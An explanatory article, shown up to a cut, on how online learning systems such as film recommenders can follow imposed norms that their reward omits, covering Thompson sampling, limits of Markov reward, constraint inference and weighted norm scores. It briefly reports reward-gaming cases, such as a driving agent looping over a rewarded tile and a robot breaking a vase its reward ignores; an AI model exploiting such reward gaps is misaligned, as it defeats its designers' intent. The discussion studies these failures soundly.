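# Reward feedback and imposed norms in systems that learn after deployment

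## What a learning system's reward leaves out

An online learner is a system that keeps changing its behaviour in response to feedback while people use it. Film recommenders and systems that choose web advertisements commonly work this way. After each action, the learner receives a number, the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Laws, ethical principles, institutions and private individuals also place requirements, called imposed norms, on these systems, but the reward often does not reflect them. Machine learning researchers have proposed several ways to make a learner follow imposed norms while it continues to learn from reward.

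A film recommender that serves a family might use a child's rating of each film as its reward. Suppose the parents have ruled out horror films. If the child gives five stars to both a horror film and a cartoon, the recommender receives the same reward for each, with no indication that one is unsuitable. A recommender that succeeds in earning high ratings will therefore offer the child more horror.

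### Learning from reward

A policy is a learner's rule for picking an action in a given situation. For the recommender, the situation might be the child's age, the time of day and the films on offer, and the action is recommending one film. The usual mathematical model is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a situation, picks one option and observes the reward of that option only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them learns about a machine only by playing it. The recommender never observes how the child would have rated the films it did not show, so it needs exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain rewards to learn about them. Exploration can lose reward, and regret is the amount lost compared with always taking the best action. If the best film would please the child nine times in ten and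 the recommender shows one that pleases seven times in ten, the regret for that evening is 0.2.

Regret does not account for the imposed norm, so violations, the actions that break the norm, must be counted separately. A learner can have low regret and still commit many violations. Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) measured both in *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*. They took 100 users and 1,000 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and estimated the missing ratings. They randomly assigned each user an age, in the proportions of the US census, and set which genres were off limits for each age band. A film was off limits if any of its genres was. The learner was shown a film and chose a user to recommend it to.

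Over 50,000 recommendations, a learner that followed reward alone committed between about 22,000 and 27,700 violations, depending on the set of runs. A learner that had the whole grid and removed the forbidden options before choosing committed none. Its average regret was about 0.04 higher per recommendation, for rewards between 0 and 1. The ages and rules were synthetic, so these counts don't show how many violations would occur in real families. But there too, a learner that never receives the rules has no basis for avoiding violations.

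### Thompson sampling

Many online learners explore by Thompson sampling, a method that William R. Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials and that internet companies took up some eighty years later. In the simplest case the reward is a success or a failure, and the learner keeps a count of each for every option. The two counts determine a range of plausible success rates (formally, a beta distribution), which is wide after a few trials and narrow after many. Each round then has three steps:

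1. For every option, draw one plausible success rate at random from its range.
2. Take the option with the highest draw.
3. Observe the result and add one to that option's count of successes or failures. The counts of the other options stay as they were.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through a case with three options, which could be three films. The first has pleased viewers in 600 of 1,000 showings, the second in 400 of 1,000 and the third in 2 of 5. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the best estimate, shows the first film and will probably keep showing it forever, although the third may well be better. A learner that occasionally shows a random film tries the second and third equally often, but trials of the second are a waste because, after 1,000 showings, there is almost no chance that it is the best. Thompson sampling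 picks each film with the probability, given the counts so far, that it is the best of the three. These probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it keeps testing the third film, which could turn out to be the best, and almost never shows the second.

Russo and colleagues simulated three options with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy learner that happens to try the worst option first, and succeeds twice, stays with it because its estimate for the other two is still 0.5 and further successes confirm the choice. Over 1,000 rounds, Thompson sampling's regret per round fell toward zero, but the greedy learner's did not.

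The version for contextual bandits replaces the counts with weights. For each option, the learner estimates how much each feature of the situation adds to the reward and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It draws a plausible set of weights for every option, applies them to the current situation, takes the option with the highest result and updates that option's weights.

Suppose the third film, with its five showings, is the horror film. Thompson sampling will pick it in about 18 per cent of rounds at this stage, even though its record is worse than the first film's. The algorithm treats a film it has hardly ever shown only as one with a wide range of plausible success rates. Some violations therefore come from exploration alone, before the child has shown any taste for horror. If the child then turns out to like the film more than six times in ten, exploration ends and the violations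 become the settled policy.

### Four kinds of norm

Parents can mean different things by a rule about violent films, and the suitable methods depend on which they mean. Under an absolute prohibition, the recommender must never show one. A limit on average allows some, as long as their expected number stays under a ceiling, such as five in every hundred recommendations. A preference to be weighed has no ceiling, and the parents would accept a little more violence in exchange for enough enjoyment, though they would rather have less.

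An example shows how these three differ. Suppose that in every hundred films, a cautious policy yields 70 that the child likes and no violations, while a bold policy yields 90 and three violations. Under an absolute prohibition, the cautious policy is better. Under a limit of five violations per hundred films, the bold policy is better, and its three violations carry no penalty. If the parents weigh violations against liked films, the better policy depends on *w*, the number of liked films needed to offset one violation. The bold policy scores 90 − 3*w*, which exceeds the cautious policy's 70 when *w* is below about 6.7.

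People often put norms ahead of their own preferences. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) mention a patient whose doctor has prescribed a diet and a driver who wants to get home faster than the speed limit allows. When a learner cannot avoid every violation, an absolute prohibition also becomes a matter of priority in practice, with fewer violations ranking above any amount of reward.

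A conditional duty applies only in certain circumstances. The parents might forbid thrillers after nine o'clock on school nights, or allow a war film if an adult is watching too. Some conditional duties take effect when a rule is broken. If the recommender has shown a film that the parents had ruled out, it should perhaps tell them and keep the sequel off the next day's list. Prohibitions and ceilings specify what should not happen, but not what the system should do if it does happen, so a learner with very few violations may still handle every one of them badly.

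Rossi and Mattei describe a formal language for conditional statements, the CP-net, which lists conditional preferences such as "if the car is a convertible, red is better". In one approach they report, one CP-net holds a person's tastes, another holds the ethical priorities, and a program measures the distance between them. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's tastes. Otherwise, it searches down the person's ranking for an acceptable compromise.

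### Feedback on the norm after release

Learners also differ in whether anyone tells them about violations after release. In the film experiment, a teacher (the person or program that supplies labels or demonstrations of acceptable behaviour) answered a fixed number of queries before release, marking each of the learner's choices as acceptable or not. After release, the learner continued to receive ratings but no longer received these marks. Balakrishnan and colleagues chose this setup because a parent who sets up an account may give some examples but will not go on to judge every recommendation.

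When a learner receives only reward feedback after release, its estimate of the reward keeps improving, but its idea of the norm does not change, errors included. If the teacher never labelled a horror comedy and the learner has wrongly classed it as acceptable, each good rating makes the mistake more frequent and nothing corrects it. If feedback on the norm also continues, the learner can revise its idea of the norm and keep a running count of violations, which it needs to keep their average below a set limit. Existing bandit algorithms handle some cases in which the rules are explicit and feedback on them continues, or in which the rules amount to a budget. Balakrishnan and colleagues also suggest a middle course for later work, in which the learner can occasionally question the teacher after release.

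### Why designers do not simply write the norm into the reward

One remedy is to subtract something from the reward whenever the recommender shows an unsuitable film, but this requires somebody to recognise every unsuitable film in advance, which is difficult. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to an employment contract. An ideal contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Economists and lawyers have long held that nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it does not state what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

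The reasons for the gaps also apply to rewards. Designers do not think of every case, and working out the ones they do think of takes time and money. Current methods cannot teach a learner some distinctions that matter to people. Designers also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the reward after seeing the system at work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

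"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" illustrates the problem of incomplete rewards with a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward does not mention vases. A human worker would walk round the vase even if her contract did not mention vases either. Unlike the robot, which has only the written terms, she is also bound by implied terms that courts and custom supply. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

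Strengthening the reward can make outcomes worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from the economics of incentives, which is that when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong pay for that part draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test, and a fixed salary may be better for the pupils. The same concern applies to a recommender that becomes very good at raising ratings, because suitability is harder to measure than ratings.

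A list of forbidden genres is itself a written rule, and it will be incomplete for the same reasons as the reward. A film with the label "drama" may be more violent than most horror films. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go further. They think that building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right answer varies with the case. Nobody minds the broken vase if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the vase is sacred. They would prefer machines that can consult outside sources of norms, as the worker does. Keeping the norm separate from the reward therefore doesn't close the gaps, but it does let people who had no hand in the reward, such as parents, state the norm and change it, and it lets an auditor count violations.

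### Requirements that no reward on single steps can express

Even a designer who foresaw every case might be unable to express the task as a reward. Most learning algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any such reward. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. In another, a learner faces two situations with two possible actions and should use each action in exactly one situation.

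The second example can be restated with a weekend of films. The recommender shows one film on Saturday and one on Sunday, and the parents want one cartoon and one adventure film, in either order. Let the reward be *a* for a cartoon on Saturday, *b* for an adventure film on Saturday, *c* for a cartoon on Sunday and *d* for an adventure film on Sunday. The acceptable weekends earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. If both acceptable weekends earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have the larger total. But both pairs total *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of the four numbers works. Raising *a*, for instance, increases the reward for two cartoons as much as the reward for a cartoon followed by an adventure film.

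To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small artificial environments, most with four situations and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, a reward existed for only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Parents and legislators don't choose norms at random, so these shares are little guide to how often a reward exists for real norms. Abel and colleagues also provide a more practical tool, an algorithm that determines in reasonable time whether a given task in a known environment has a Markov reward, and returns one if it does.

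One reply to the weekend example is that its description of the situation leaves out too much. If the description of Sunday includes what the child saw on Saturday, the designer can reward a different film on Sunday, and the problem disappears. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about the original example and credits the construction to later work by Abel and co-authors.

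A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that runs alongside the learner and tracks its progress through a task. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the stages are finding equipment, finding gold or platinum, and reaching the market, where the learner receives the reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) explains that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov once the current stage is included in the situation. However, somebody must know which parts of the past matter, the learner has more situations to learn about, and a fixed number of stages cannot hold every history. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) lists extensions that add counters or other memory to address this last limit.

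The remedy does not work at all for a limit on an average. Suppose the parents allow an average of one violent film a week. A quiet schedule gives the child five enjoyable films a week and no violent ones, while a lively schedule gives nine enjoyable films and two violent ones. The quiet schedule ranks higher because the lively one breaks the limit. But tossing a coin each week to choose between them gives an average of seven enjoyable films and one violent film, which is within the limit and better than the quiet schedule. A single reward cannot rank the coin toss above both schedules, because its expected total is midway between theirs. Bowling and colleagues make the argument more generally, listing five conditions that a person's preferences must meet for one reward to represent them and showing that a limit on an average can violate two.

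Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that several objectives can be combined into one reward only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets, a single reward cannot encode strict priority of one objective over another or a threshold on one of them. These results require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones. If the reward only has to make one particular policy the best, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, a suitable reward always exists. The stricter requirement is the relevant one for an online learner, because it acts on imperfect policies while it learns.

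The two obstacles therefore affect different norms. A ban on certain films is easy to express as a penalty, but the designer doesn't know exactly which films it covers. For a limit that must hold on average, or a strict priority, even a designer with a perfect list of the films would have no single reward that ranks every policy as the norm does. A reward with several components helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of policies that always take the same action in the same situation, some reward of this kind can characterise the set. For the weekend, one component could count cartoons and another adventure films, and each would have to reach one.

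### Where a norm can enter

A norm that the reward leaves out can reach the learner at six points:

- the data, when a teacher supplies labels or demonstrations from which the learner infers what is acceptable;
- the score, when the learner adds an estimate of acceptability to its estimate of reward before comparing the options, as in Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, the algorithm that Balakrishnan and colleagues built for the film recommender;
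- the choice of policy, when the system holds one policy that follows the norm and another that seeks reward, and selects between them from moment to moment;
- the set of allowed actions, when a shield removes or replaces forbidden actions before the system carries them out;
- the training objective, when each violation has a price that rises while violations exceed their limit;
- the starting policy, when the learner begins by imitating demonstrations and incurs a penalty for moving far from them.

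## Inferring a norm from examples

Parents who cannot list every film they object to can still say yes or no to a particular one, and they may have been choosing films for their child for years. A learner can work out the norm from examples such as labels on its own choices, demonstrations of acceptable behaviour, or a record of past decisions.

### Labels on the learner's own choices

In the film experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the teacher's marks are labels of this kind. A learner can process them much as a contextual bandit processes rewards, raising the weights of a film's features after a yes and lowering them after a no. If comedy ends up with a weight of +1 and horror with −1, a horror comedy scores 0, and the learner has no basis for a decision until the teacher labels one. The designer separately chooses whether to pick the questions for the teacher at random or adaptively.

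Labels include refusals, which demonstrations of good behaviour do not. But the learner has to propose something unacceptable to get a refusal. This is harmless on a trial list before release, but after release each refusal records a violation. Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis that reviews fifteen years of norm-detection techniques, that agents learning by trial and error commit several violations before they identify the norm. Agents that only observe others are safer, but they may miss a prohibition when everyone they watch complies with it.

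### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds a policy that earns a lot of it, while inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be best. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces the idea to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and credits Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with bringing it into reinforcement learning in 2000.

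The usual method describes each step by a few features, such as minutes of violence or minutes of singing, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used it to learn a norm in the game Pac-Man. In outline, it works like this:

1. Average each feature over the demonstrations.
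2. Pick a trial weight for each feature.
3. Find the policy that earns the most under those weights, and average the features over its behaviour.
4. Compare the two sets of averages, adjust the weights to narrow the gap, and return to step 3.

If the parents' choices average two minutes of violence an evening and the trial policy's choices average nine, the weight on violence must decrease.

Many different rewards pass this test. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstrations. An early algorithm by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng returned a set of candidate weightings, and the designer chose among them by inspecting the resulting policies. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which narrows the choice by assuming that people usually, but not always, take good paths. A path with total reward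 *R* has probability exp(*R*) / *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of exp(*R*) over all possible paths. The learner then picks the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

Even a learned reward that fits the examples well does not separate the norm from the task. A single set of weights represents both a driver's hurry and her habit of stopping at red lights. The reward therefore assigns a penalty to running a red light, and a large enough saving of time will outweigh it.

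### Constraint inference

Constraint inference separates the task reward from the norm. The designer supplies the reward, which is often easy to write, and the learner looks for prohibitions that explain why the demonstrator passed up paths with a higher reward. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. The lower bridge is quicker, but an expert takes the upper one because a lion is on the lower one. The learner trains in a simulator that has no lion, but it can still infer from the expert's detour that the lower bridge is forbidden, without knowing why.

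Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into an algorithm, using the maximum entropy formula. A prohibition removes paths, so *Z* shrinks and each remaining path becomes more probable. The best prohibition is the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated path. The algorithm builds up a list:

1. Start with no prohibitions and compute the probability of each path under the known reward.
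2. For each candidate prohibition (on a place, an action or a feature), add up the probability of the paths it would remove. Reject the candidate if it would remove a demonstration.
3. Add the candidate with the largest total to the list.
4. Recompute the probabilities and repeat. Stop when a further prohibition hardly improves the match between predicted and observed paths.

KL divergence measures the match by calculating how far one probability distribution is from another. Adding prohibitions one at a time avoids searching every combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting list always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best list of the same length.

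In a small worked example, a garden is a three-by-three grid of squares, with a gate on the left of the middle row, a lawn in the centre and a shed on the right. A gardener walks from the gate to the shed, moving one column to the right at each step, either straight ahead or diagonally. She has three routes, one of 2 metres across the lawn and two of 2.8 metres around it. The known reward is −1 per metre. In ten walks, she goes around the upper side five times and the lower side five times.

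With no prohibition, the formula gives the lawn route a probability of 53 per cent and each detour 23 per cent. Forbidding the lawn raises the probability of each detour to 50 per cent, which makes the ten walks about 2,000 times as probable. The algorithm cannot infer a ban on either detour, because the gardener used both. It therefore infers that the lawn is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations, and every prohibition it selected was a true one. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on a floor, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly placed prohibitions in the middle of the obstacle, but it also placed three spurious ones elsewhere. The test with volunteers is more informative, because the simulated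 walkers chose their paths by the same formula that the algorithm assumes.

Checking every candidate is impossible when situations vary continuously, as they do for a robot with many joints. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with a neural network that estimates whether an action is permitted. They trained a policy to get as much reward as it could within the current prohibitions, then adjusted the network to forbid what the policy did and the expert did not, and repeated the two steps. An extra term in the training limited the number of prohibitions. In one test, an agent meant to drive round a track could get more reward by moving back and forth over a single rewarded tile. After learning from an expert's laps, it drove round the track.

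A harder test is whether a prohibition learned from one agent also works for another. Anwar and colleagues took a prohibition learned from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to a robot with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot with a different task. Both performed as well as an expert. Prohibitions from two comparison methods also produced no violations, but the robots received less reward than one that ignored the prohibition, even though that robot's runs were cut short as a result. Counting violations alone would not have revealed that the comparison methods forbade far too much.

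These methods forbid single steps, so they cannot learn a norm about order, such as a cartoon before an adventure film. *ILCL* (2025) handles such norms by learning logical rules about sequences. It tests the learned rules in the training environments and in new, randomly generated ones, and counts a whole run as a violation if any step breaks the true rule.

### Three explanations for one detour

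The gardener's ten walks do not prove that the lawn is off limits. She may be free to cross it but dislike wet shoes, or she may not know that the ground there is firm enough to walk on. Suppose she would walk an extra 5 metres to avoid wet shoes. The formula then gives the lawn route a probability under 1 per cent, so the ten walks are 93 per cent as probable as they would be under a prohibition. If she doesn't know the ground is firm enough, she chooses only between the two detours, and the walks are exactly as probable as under a prohibition.

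More walks in the same garden will not help much, but a changed garden will. Suppose somebody puts up fences that lengthen both detours to 12 metres, and later tells the gardener that the lawn is firm. The chance that she crosses it would be:

| Explanation | Garden as it was | Detours of 12 metres | Detours of 12 metres, and she knows the lawn is firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
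| Dislike worth 5 metres | under 1% | 99% | 99% |
| Ignorance of the shortcut | 0% | 0% | almost 100% |

The fences help distinguish a prohibition from a dislike of crossing the lawn, and the information helps distinguish it from ignorance. But a dislike strong enough to justify a 100-metre detour would still look like a prohibition. The difference would matter to an online learner that later found a very large reward on the other side of the lawn.

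*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, so constraint inference algorithms usually assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If the assumed reward leaves out one of the demonstrator's tastes, the algorithm mistakes that taste for a prohibition. For example, if parents never put on musicals because musicals bored them, the algorithm would infer that they had banned musicals.

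Other remedies use more varied demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a version that fits one constraint to several tasks at once, which makes it less likely to treat a taste that matters in only one task as a general rule. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that chooses where the next demonstration should start and finish to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint. Both could lead the gardener to reveal a dislike. But the active algorithm assumes that demonstrators choose their paths well for the task, so it would still infer a norm when a demonstrator doesn't know of a better path.

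A system can also make the opposite mistake and treat a norm as an inefficiency. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people who guide a robot along slow, roundabout paths because the controls limit them. It proposes a method that lets the robot find more efficient behaviour. This is an improvement when a clumsy joystick caused the detour, but if the person had taken the detour out of courtesy, the robot would learn to skip it.

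### Rules from past decisions

Alcaraz's algorithm, ARIA, is meant to extract a rule that people can read from a record of past approvals and refusals. It represents the rule as a graph of arguments. One argument stands for the decision, such as "allow the film", and the others are facts about the case, such as "war film" or "adult watching". An arrow from one argument to another means that the first defeats the second.

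Suppose "war film" attacks "allow the film", and "adult watching" attacks "war film". To judge a case, the program keeps only the decision and the arguments that are true of the case. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. If no adult is watching a war film, "war film" stands and the program forbids the film. If an adult is watching, "adult watching" defeats "war film" and the program allows it. The graph can express a norm with an exception, which a list of forbidden genres cannot do. In every case, a special argument also attacks the decision unless another argument defeats it, which lets the graph represent reasons in favour of the decision.

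ARIA finds the graph by search. It starts with the decision alone, tries graphs that differ from the current one by a single arrow, and prefers those that get fewer past decisions wrong. Among graphs with equally many errors, it prefers the one with fewer arrows. Alcaraz ran it on six public data sets, learning from 70 per cent of the cases and testing on the rest, with a support vector machine as the baseline. This is a standard classifier that does not provide a readable rule. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over ten runs:

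| Data | Cases | ARIA | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 435 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 699 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 303 | 79.3 | 57.8 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| Wine types | 178 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| Thyroid disease | 383 | 94.3 | 93.5 |

ARIA averages 91.5 and the baseline averages 89.5, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease data. Without that set, the baseline averages 95.9 and ARIA averages 93.9. ARIA therefore loses little accuracy here by using readable rules, although none of the six data sets concerns a norm.

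Alcaraz also used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The basic version of ARIA and a variant with supporting arrows both predicted 98.4 per cent of the test cases correctly, though Alcaraz gives no baseline for this set. But the two graphs express different norms. In the basic graph, the number of children can outweigh the fact that the people spared were crossing legally, while in the variant's graph nothing can. Past decisions can therefore be as ambiguous as the gardener's walks, and a test on more cases of the same kind may not expose the difference. If the graph is readable, somebody can at least notice the difference and ask the people who made the decisions.

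ARIA also needs someone to say which decision to explain. In the pipeline Alcaraz proposes, a separate program first detects which norms are in force, and ARIA then finds their exceptions. The detection step also makes mistakes. One tool in Alcaraz's review, which extracts norms from software projects' bug reports, found 74 per cent of the norms, and 73 per cent of the items it extracted were norms.

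### Situations that no example covers

If the gardener had taken the upper detour on all ten walks, forbidding the lower one would raise the probability of each walk from one half to one. The algorithm would then add that prohibition too, although she may simply have a habit. Taken to its limit, this reasoning forbids everything the demonstrator did not do. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this, so their algorithm stops early. A larger share of its prohibitions were false when the stopping threshold was low or there were few demonstrations. A designer can instead restrict the candidates to a library of plausible prohibitions, or penalize each one added. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formula for the second approach, in which one parameter balances fit against the number of prohibitions.

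Such limits also make the algorithm miss real rules. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, one of the true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so few walkers would have made that move anyway, and the algorithm did not count its absence as evidence of a rule. Constraint inference detects only prohibitions on things the reward makes attractive. This is a particular weakness in an online learner, because its estimate of the reward keeps changing. If a child had no interest in war films when the parents were choosing, the parents' choices don't reveal a ban on them, and the learner has no prohibition to apply when the child's taste changes.

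*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) replaces some of the missing examples with imagined ones. The method first trains a model of how actions change the situation, using only safe demonstrations. The model then generates behaviour close to a demonstration but with a higher reward. The method treats this behaviour as probably forbidden, because the expert did not choose it despite the higher reward. Earlier methods learned constraints either by exploring, which can itself involve violations, or from recordings of agents that may have broken the norm. Zhang and colleagues report that, in simulated robot control, their method recovers the constraints better and leads to safer behaviour than earlier methods that learn from recordings. However, the imagined behaviour stays close to the demonstrations,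 so it provides no evidence about situations far from them.

### Demonstrators who err or disagree

Suppose the gardener is late one day and cuts across the lawn. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can then no longer infer that the lawn is forbidden, even if the gardener kept off it on nine other walks, because any prohibition it infers must allow every demonstrated path. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this drawback and leave fixing it to later work.

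A natural remedy is to allow for a norm that people sometimes break. Assume that the gardener breaks it on one walk in ten and otherwise picks either detour with equal probability. Nine detours and one crossing are then about 70 times as probable as they would be with no norm, so the single crossing doesn't cancel the evidence for the norm. Alcaraz's review includes a method like this by Stephen Cranefield and colleagues, which compares the probability that a norm exists with the probability that it doesn't, and works where people regularly both follow and break norms. In their tests, behaviour that complied with the norm could emerge after few observations.

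Inferring a norm is harder when demonstrators differ, as they may in their tastes or in the norms they accept. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) deals with differences in taste. Its algorithm groups the demonstrations, estimates each group's preferences, and looks for prohibitions that all the groups share. The test used twenty simulated walks on a grid of 36 squares, ten by walkers who preferred grass and ten by walkers who preferred rocks, without telling the algorithm which were which. The algorithm correctly forbade the water that neither type could enter, but it also forbade several dry squares that no walker had visited.

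The method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the same prohibitions, and it considers forbidding a square only if none of them entered it. If one parent allows war films and the other does not, the first parent's choices rule out a ban, so the most permissive demonstrator sets the norm for everyone. Several techniques in Alcaraz's review try to separate personal norms from group norms, mostly by comparing many individuals or by checking which behaviour others punish. A family account has at most two parents to compare, and Alcaraz describes distinguishing the two kinds of norm by observing a single individual as an open problem.

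## Adding a learned norm to the reward estimate

Once a learner has inferred a norm from examples, it needs a way to choose when an option has a high estimated reward but probably breaks the norm. Balakrishnan and colleagues designed an algorithm for this, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, which gives every option one score for reward and another for the norm, then adds the two using weights that someone sets in advance.

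### The two phases

Before release, the learner puts a set number of questions, *N*, to a teacher. Each question has four steps:

1. The teacher presents a situation, such as a film with its genres.
2. The learner picks an option, either at random or by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible value for each option and takes the highest.
3. The teacher marks the choice as acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0).
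4. The learner adjusts its estimate of how much each feature of the situation adds to the acceptability of that option.

The learner can use these answers to compute a norm score for any option. The score, usually between 0 and 1, estimates how acceptable the option is. The paper uses the same symbol for the teacher's "acceptable" and for a violation, although the learner should seek the first and avoid the second. The learner tries to choose options with a high norm score, while violations are a separate count that only somebody who knows the true norm can keep.

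After release, the learner repeats these steps in every round:

1. For each option, draw a plausible reward from the current reward estimate.
2. For each option, draw a plausible norm score from the estimate made before release.
3. Take the option with the highest value of σ × sampled reward + (1 − σ) × sampled norm score.
4. Observe the reward and update the reward estimate for that option.

The reward weight, σ, ranges from 0, where the learner follows only the norm, to 1, where it follows only reward. In the demonstration that accompanied *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018), users could adjust σ and add more examples, and the program highlighted the genres that most influenced each decision.

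The second phase doesn't change the norm estimate or its uncertainty. The reward draws vary less as ratings accumulate, but the norm draws vary as much as they did at release. If the teacher answered few questions about a forbidden option, its norm score keeps varying from round to round, and an occasional high draw can let the learner choose that option, however long it has been running.

### A fixed weight as an exchange rate

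Suppose film A has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a norm score of 0.1, while film B has a reward of 0.5 and a norm score of 0.9. If the draws equal these estimates, the combined scores are:

| σ | Film A | Film B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | B |
| 2/3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | tie |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |

Film A leads by 0.4 on reward and film B leads by 0.8 on the norm. The two advantages cancel when 0.4σ = 0.8(1 − σ), which gives σ = 2/3.

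A fixed σ therefore makes one point of norm score worth (1 − σ)/σ points of reward, which is three points at σ = 0.25, one at 0.5 and a third of a point at 0.75. At σ = 0.25, film B's lead on the norm is worth 2.4 points of reward. Film A's reward cannot exceed B's by that much if rewards stop at 1. But if the reward were minutes watched, the learner would choose A if it were watched for three minutes longer than B.

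Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 helps only when the norm scores are far apart. Suppose the teacher never labelled a horror comedy, and the learner gives it a norm score of 0.6 and a cartoon 0.8. At σ = 0.25, a reward difference of 0.6 offsets this gap, and a child who loves horror could easily reward the horror comedy that much more than the cartoon.

A designer who knew the smallest gap, *g*, between acceptable and forbidden options could prevent any reward from outweighing the norm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this requires keeping σ below *g*/(1 + *g*). For a gap of 0.8, the limit is about 0.44. However, a learner that works from examples doesn't know its smallest gap, and random draws can take a sampled reward above 1. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez sought a guarantee of this kind for several learners at once. Their procedure designs the learners' environment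 so that they learn to put a shared ethical objective before their individual ones.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted sum can always be rewritten as one ordinary reward. A fixed weight therefore cannot enforce a strict priority any more than a single reward can. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a fixed weight also misses some reasonable compromises.

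A third film, C, is a compromise that no setting of the slider puts first. It has a reward of 0.65 and a norm score of 0.55. Neither A nor B beats it on both measures, and parents who wanted the most enjoyable film with a norm score of at least 0.5 would choose it. But C beats B only when σ is above 0.7, and it beats A only when σ is below about 0.64.

The combined score also doesn't show how much of it came from the reward estimate and how much from the norm. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* gives the example of a system that averages the rewards for two moral values. Rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0, even though the second pair satisfies one value completely and the other not at all. Similarly, at σ = 0.5, a delightful but forbidden film gets the same score as a mediocre film of doubtful suitability.

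### What the regret theorems establish

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove two upper bounds on regret, which differ in what they count as the best action. In the first theorem, the best action is the one with the highest reward, whatever the norm requires. With high probability, the regret after *T* rounds is at most

σ × *L*(*T*) + (1 − σ) × *c* × *T* × *D*

where *L*(*T*) is the existing bound for ordinary contextual Thompson sampling, *c* is the largest size of a situation's list of features, and *D* is meant to measure how far the norm is from the reward.

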